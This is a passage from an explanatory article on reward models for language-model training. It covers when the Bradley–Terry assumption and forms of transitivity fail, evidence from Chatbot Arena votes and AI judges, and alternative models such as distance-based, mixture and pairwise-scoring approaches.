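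It is still unclear how often these errors matter in real training. In October 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* described how DPO is affected when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails as a less studied question.

### One pair per prompt

Real datasets rarely contain all three comparisons from the examples. Sun and colleagues note that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. By contrast, they describe a public leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. With one pair per prompt, the labels for a single prompt can't violate any form of transitivity, because a violation requires at least three answers.

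The problem remains because the network has to score answers that nobody has compared, using features that answers to different prompts share. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point: a label doesn't show which qualities decided the choice, so a Bradley–Terry model relies on patterns from similar examples.

Suppose a third of the prompts pair a flawed answer with its corrected version, a third pair a flawed answer with one that takes a different approach, and a third pair a corrected answer with one that takes a different approach. If the network distinguishes these three kinds of answer but otherwise treats the prompts alike, it learns the same scores as if people had compared all three kinds for a single prompt. A more flexible network could learn a larger gap between flawed and corrected answers for the prompts where people compared only those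 two. But in reinforcement learning, the language model may produce all three kinds of answer to any of these prompts, and no three scores can then match people's choices.

Some datasets fit Bradley–Terry because of how they are built. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the model is exact if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. But if developers label answers by their source, the scores show which source an answer probably came from, which may not match how people would choose between the answers.

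In other datasets, the mix of pairs across prompts affects what the reward model learns, just as the choice of pairs did for a single prompt. Developers might collect many pairs that compare a draft with a revision, and many that compare a draft with an alternative approach, but none that compare a revision with an alternative. If people's preferences matched those in the second example, the reward model would predict that they choose the revision over the alternative 94 percent of the time, but they would actually choose it 45 percent of the time.

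## Which reward models allow for similarity, and do they work better?

The percentages for answers A, A′ and B in the previous section were invented. To look for the same pattern in real preferences, researchers would need people to compare every pair among several answers to one prompt, with enough labels per pair to measure a percentage. Ordinary preference data has only one pair per prompt. Votes on chatbots come closer to this, and show that people choose between near-copies more decisively than Bradley–Terry predicts. Models that allow for this have fitted the votes only slightly better so far, and some of them don't produce the single reward that training relies on.

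### Votes on chatbots

On the website Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site's leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested those scores on 1.8 million votes among 129 models. They sorted pairs of models by how closely related they are, and let each kind of pair have its own multiplier k:

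log-odds of a over b = k(a,b) × (s(a) − s(b)),

where s is a model's score and k is 1 for unrelated models. The estimates were 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models imply 60.3 percent. A later set of votes, with different models and a thirteenth of the data, gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

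These results contradict Bradley–Terry's multiplication rule, but strong transitivity is a looser condition. Suppose version a scores g points higher than version b, and an unrelated model c scores slightly lower than b. The log-odds are 1.37g for a against b, and g plus the gap between b and c for a against c. Strong transitivity therefore fails only if c is less than 0.37g below b. Related models are typically about half a point apart, and at that distance a would beat b 66 percent of the time and an unrelated model as strong as b 62 percent of the time. This violation is much smaller than the one for the Caltech gambles, where the figures were 95 and 78 percent.

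In the later votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that similar wording predicted decisive votes so well that knowing which models were related added almost nothing. In an earlier sample, similar formatting was the best predictor, and knowing which models were related still added information. Similar meaning was a weaker predictor in both samples. Because the votes are pooled across people and prompts, differences in taste could also produce this pattern if related models share the features that voters disagree about.

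Because reward models score individual answers, not chatbots, Bakshi and colleagues also analysed 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, many of them between summaries from the same model. The multiplier for those pairs was 1.17, but it fell to 1.02 and 1.08 when they fitted the two parts of the dataset separately. Labelers also chose less decisively between summaries with similar meanings, the opposite of what the similarity explanation predicts. The researchers call this test inconclusive.

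### Choices by AI judges

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between the same two options many times. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in several sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. The researchers measured the average amount by which P(a,c) fell short of what strong transitivity requires, then subtracted the shortfall expected from noise. The remaining shortfall was positive for every model and set they report, even with the prompt wording and option order held fixed. For jokes, it ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points.

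They conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because their noise benchmark assumes that each choice depends on the difference between the two items' average win rates, which only approximates the full family of one-score models. Some of the violations look more like confusion than preference. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 14B was inconsistent about whether Denver is one of the largest American cities. Strong transitivity failed in 13.8 percent of its triples that included Denver, compared with 5.7 percent overall.

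In *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), an AI judge compared survey answers in 11,841 triples. Weak transitivity held in 98 percent of them and strong transitivity in 80 percent. If the three probabilities in each weakly transitive triple had come in random order, strong transitivity would have held in only about a third of those triples. One score per answer therefore seems to work better here than it did for the gambles in earlier experiments, perhaps because the judge compared answers on one quality at a time, such as knowledge or uncertainty.

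*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often AI judges' choices between long answers to questions formed cycles, which violate even weak transitivity. The rates were 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. They would be lower as a share of all triples, because the study leaves out triples where one answer has already beaten both others, which rules out a cycle.

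### Near-duplicate answers

Similar answers can also distort rewards by making one kind of answer too common in the data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that adding a near-copy of an existing answer should hardly change any reward. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training with a small penalty on large rewards fails this test. It fails because the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rates, and each copy adds another comparison with the same kind of opponent.

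In their demonstration, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, it gave descriptions about art the highest.

Their solution gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Near-copies then split roughly the weight one answer would have had. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In the Paris example, adding the near-copies barely changed the rewards from this method.

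The proof assumes that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair, and that each annotator's rewards for two answers differ by at most a fixed constant times the distance between the answers. Under the second assumption, people would split almost evenly between nearly identical answers. The opposite happens with Savage's bicycles. It can also happen with answers that differ by only one wrong word, since nearly everyone will choose the correct one.

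The weights also don't fix the reversed ranking from the previous section, where 55 percent of people prefer B to the corrected answer A′, 56 percent prefer B to the flawed answer A, and 95 percent prefer A′ to A. Bradley–Terry ranks A′ above B whenever A has more than about 11 percent of the weight. If the method treats A and A′ as near-copies, each gets about a quarter of the weight and B gets half, so A′ still ranks first.

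### Choosing from three or more answers

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, study a problem that arises when annotators choose from more than two answers. Suppose 60 percent of people want one kind of answer, 40 percent want another, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. If the choice is between two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose each popular answer 30 percent of the time and the less popular one 40 percent. Luce's formula then gives the less popular kind a higher reward, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With only one answer of each kind, people split 60 to 40 and the more popular kind gets the higher reward.

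This is Debreu's objection again, so it is a reason to train on pairs, not a reason to abandon Bradley–Terry for pairs.

Xu and colleagues trained reward models on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time, however many answers they saw. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test cases. When each training example instead had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50 percent. The three GPT-4 answers split 70 percent of the choices, so each was chosen about 23 percent of the time, less often than the single GPT-3.5 answer, which was chosen 30 percent of the time.

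The argument depends on people being indifferent between answers of the same kind. Bakshi and colleagues ran a similar test on four AI judges. In a set of three answers, they replaced one from an unrelated model with one from a close relative of one of the other two models. If the judges had treated the two related answers as interchangeable, the odds of their choosing the third answer over either one would have doubled. The odds rose by only about 10 percent with choices pooled across prompts. Within prompts, they rose by about 3 percent, which could be chance.

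Some training methods handle near-duplicates badly even when annotators compare only two answers. Xu and colleagues describe one that scores an answer by the probability that the language model gives it. Suppose annotators prefer one kind of answer 60 to 40, and that kind has 10 possible phrasings while the other has 100. To match the annotators' preferences, the model has to make each popular phrasing 1.5 times as likely as each of the others. It then gives the popular kind of answer only 15/115, or 13 percent, of the time. DPO avoids this problem because it scores an answer by how much its probability has changed from the original model's.

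### Dividing the reward gap by a distance

The moderate utility model can also serve as a reward model. It is Bradley–Terry with the reward gap between two answers divided by the distance between them. The multipliers for related chatbots are an example, since multiplying the gap by k is the same as dividing it by a distance of 1/k. These distances run from 0.73 for two versions of one model to 1 for unrelated models. The distance between two models is therefore never more than the sum of their distances to a third, so moderate transitivity holds.

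To allow for similarity, the noise has to vary between pairs of answers to the same prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the reward gap by a noise level that depends only on the prompt. For answers to one prompt, this is still Bradley–Terry with every reward rescaled by the same amount, so strong transitivity holds.

Including the distance between options in the model can correct the reversed ranking. If A and A′ are both at distance 1 from B, the model fits the choices between A, A′ and B exactly with a distance of 1/73 between A and A′, a reward for A′ that is 0.04 higher than A's, and a reward for B that is 0.20 higher than that of A′. These rewards rank the options B, A′, A, which is what most people prefer.

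However, three percentages can't determine two reward gaps and three distances. The distances have to come from other information, such as the text of the answers, or from a pattern that many prompts share. Bakshi and colleagues used either family relationships or text similarity, which added four to six parameters, including some for ties.

Their correction slightly improved predictions for votes left out of the fitting. Plain Bradley–Terry put the log-odds between related models about 9 percent too close to zero, and the multipliers reduced this error to about 4 percent. The overall prediction loss fell by about 0.1 percent, almost entirely because the correction also predicted ties better. Family multipliers fitted to the older votes did not clearly improve predictions of winners when applied to the newer votes without refitting. The leaderboard hardly changed, and no two related models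 swapped places.

The gain is small partly because related models are usually close in strength. Increasing the log-odds between them by 10 percent moves a typical win rate by only about one percentage point. A lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one can compare them directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes measured the win rate to within 3 points. With plain scores based only on votes against unrelated models, an error of about 2.5 points remained however many votes they simulated.

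A distance model still gives each answer one reward, so reinforcement learning could use it without other changes. But the rewards no longer reflect how widely people agree. In the example above, the corrected answer A′ gets a reward only 0.04 higher than the flawed answer A. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, reinforcement learning would make A′ only 1.5 times as likely as A, although 95 percent of people prefer it. That is reasonable if the correction is like the bell on the bicycle, which everyone wants but values little, but it would be a bad result if the flaw were a wrong dose of medicine. Choices between pairs can't distinguish these cases, so developers would also need to ask people how much the difference matters.

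### Correlated errors

Another way to get the distances is to estimate how strongly the errors in judging two options are correlated, as in Thurstone's general model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), by Ameli and colleagues, includes such a model for Chatbot Arena. The paper lists strong transitivity as a property a ranking model should have, but a model with unequal correlations guarantees only moderate transitivity.

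This model learns which pairs are easy to compare from the votes alone, and the votes seem to contain too little information for that. Bakshi and colleagues tested a version with four parameters per chatbot. It reduced the overall loss by at most 0.02 percent, and it did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of chatbots that were not compared in its training data. After they added the six parameters for family relationships, it did about as well on the older votes as their own correction.

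More votes would not completely solve this problem. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't reveal all the correlations. For example, adding the same random error to every chatbot would raise all the correlations, but the error would cancel in every comparison.

### Scoring pairs directly

A model can also drop the single score and predict each comparison from both answers. The general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, does this with several numbers per answer. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, x and y, and

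log-odds of a over b = x(a) × y(b) − y(a) × x(b).

If y is 1 for every answer, this is Bradley–Terry with x as the reward. If y can vary, the formula can fit any three percentages for three answers, including a cycle, so it guarantees no form of transitivity. Bakshi and colleagues found that this flexibility barely improved predictions of Arena votes left out of the fitting.

Without a single reward, training needs a different goal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game in which each of two players offers a language model and wins when people prefer its answer. The solution is a model that no other model beats more than half the time. In the example with A, A′ and B, that model always gives B, because B beats both A and A′.

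*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests a similar idea from voting theory, the maximal lottery, which picks options at random with probabilities that no other lottery can beat by majority vote. With artificial preferences over two options, standard training almost always produced the one that most people preferred. When a third option was added, standard training switched almost entirely to the less popular of the original two, while the maximal lottery kept picking the majority's favourite.

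These methods follow the majority even when it is slim. In the example, everyone gets B although 45 percent of people prefer A′. Comparing answers also takes more computation than scoring them. For 16 answers, a pairwise judge needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 240 if each pair appears in both orders to cancel any bias towards the answer shown first. A standard reward model needs only 16 scores.

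### Mixtures of annotators

If annotators have different tastes, a model can give each type its own rewards:

P(a,b) = Σ w(k) × σ(r(k,a) − r(k,b)),

where w(k) is the share of type k and r(k,a) is the reward that this type gives to answer a. The pooled percentages can then violate all three forms of transitivity, but not the triangle inequalities that Si used to test for differences in taste.

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings to the AI models' choices, with some chance of a random pick. To check for overfitting, they left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices for them. The mixture did as well as or better than single-score models in most cases, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. For human choices about who should die in a car accident, the fitted mixture had three orderings. In the largest, with 59 percent of the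 weight, children and pregnant women tended to be saved. In another, with 26 percent, doctors and executives tended to be saved at the expense of children and pregnant women.

The mixtures don't explain all the violations. For Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas and OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fitted model used only one ordering, but the choices fell short of strong transitivity by about 3 and 8 percentage points more than expected from noise. One ordering plus random picks can't produce this excess, so either the fit missed other orderings or something else, such as correlated errors, caused the violations.

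Ordinary labels aren't enough to find the types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal the mix of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. Chawla and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that each ordering follows Bradley–Terry apart from the random picks, and repeating every comparison many times. In simulations, their method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five.

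In a related result, Procaccia and colleagues prove that with two annotators and two answers, no method can always recover the annotators' average rewards from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose one annotator almost always chooses the first answer and the other almost always chooses the second. The pooled split is about even whether both feel equally strongly or one cares a hundred times as much as the other.

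| Model | Extra information it needs | Transitivity it guarantees | One reward per answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level for each prompt | little beyond ordinary pairs | strong | yes |
| Distance between answers | a measure of similarity, or many repeated comparisons | moderate, if the triangle inequality holds | yes |
| Correlated errors | many comparisons between the same options | moderate | yes |
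| Direct scoring of pairs | comparisons of many different pairs | none | no |
| Mixture of annotators | annotators' identities, rankings or repeated comparisons | none, but the pooled percentages satisfy the triangle inequalities | one for each type |

### The cost of weaker assumptions

Strong transitivity makes preferences much easier to estimate. Shah and colleagues study how accurately one can estimate every choice probability among n options from a single comparison of each pair. If strong transitivity holds, the average squared error can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, almost as fast as under Bradley–Terry. Each comparison also gives information about other pairs, because a better option must do at least as well as a worse one against every rival. If only moderate or weak transitivity holds, the worst-case error never falls below a fixed amount, however many options there are.

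To prove this, they number the options from best to worst and set many of the choice probabilities to 1/2, so that any option ranked between an odd-numbered option and a lower-ranked even-numbered one has a choice probability of 1/2 against at least one of them. Moderate transitivity then requires only that the odd-numbered option beat the even-numbered one at least half the time. At least n²/8 probabilities can therefore take any value from 1/2 to 1, independently of one another. A single comparison of a pair can't determine its probability, and comparisons of other pairs give no information about it.

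This is a worst case, and labeling each pair many times avoids it. With 100 labels for a pair, the typical error in the measured percentage is at most 5 points, whatever form of transitivity holds. But reward models also have to score new answers that nobody has compared. They can do this without strong transitivity only if something else connects the pairs, such as a distance that depends on the text.

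Even under strong transitivity, the most accurate method that Shah and colleagues analyse has to search through all possible orderings, which is impractical for more than a few options. A faster method also becomes accurate as the number of options grows, but its error shrinks more slowly. They defend strong transitivity by citing a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox, in which it usually held even though the data ruled out specific curves such as the logistic. This is a good reason to assume strong transitivity for ordinary comparisons, but not for pairs where one option is a slightly improved copy of the other.

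*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) offers a way to let the data decide how much transitivity to assume. For three options where a usually beats b and b usually beats c, it measures the departure from Bradley–Terry as

log-odds of a over b + log-odds of b over c − log-odds of a over c.

Under Bradley–Terry, this departure is zero. Strong transitivity allows it to be as large as the smaller of the first two terms, moderate transitivity as large as the larger one, and weak transitivity as large as their sum. For the probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the first two terms are 0.41 and 1.39 and the departure is 0.94, so moderate transitivity holds and strong transitivity fails. The method estimates the probability of each form of transitivity given the data, and can use known features of the options to explain part of the departure.
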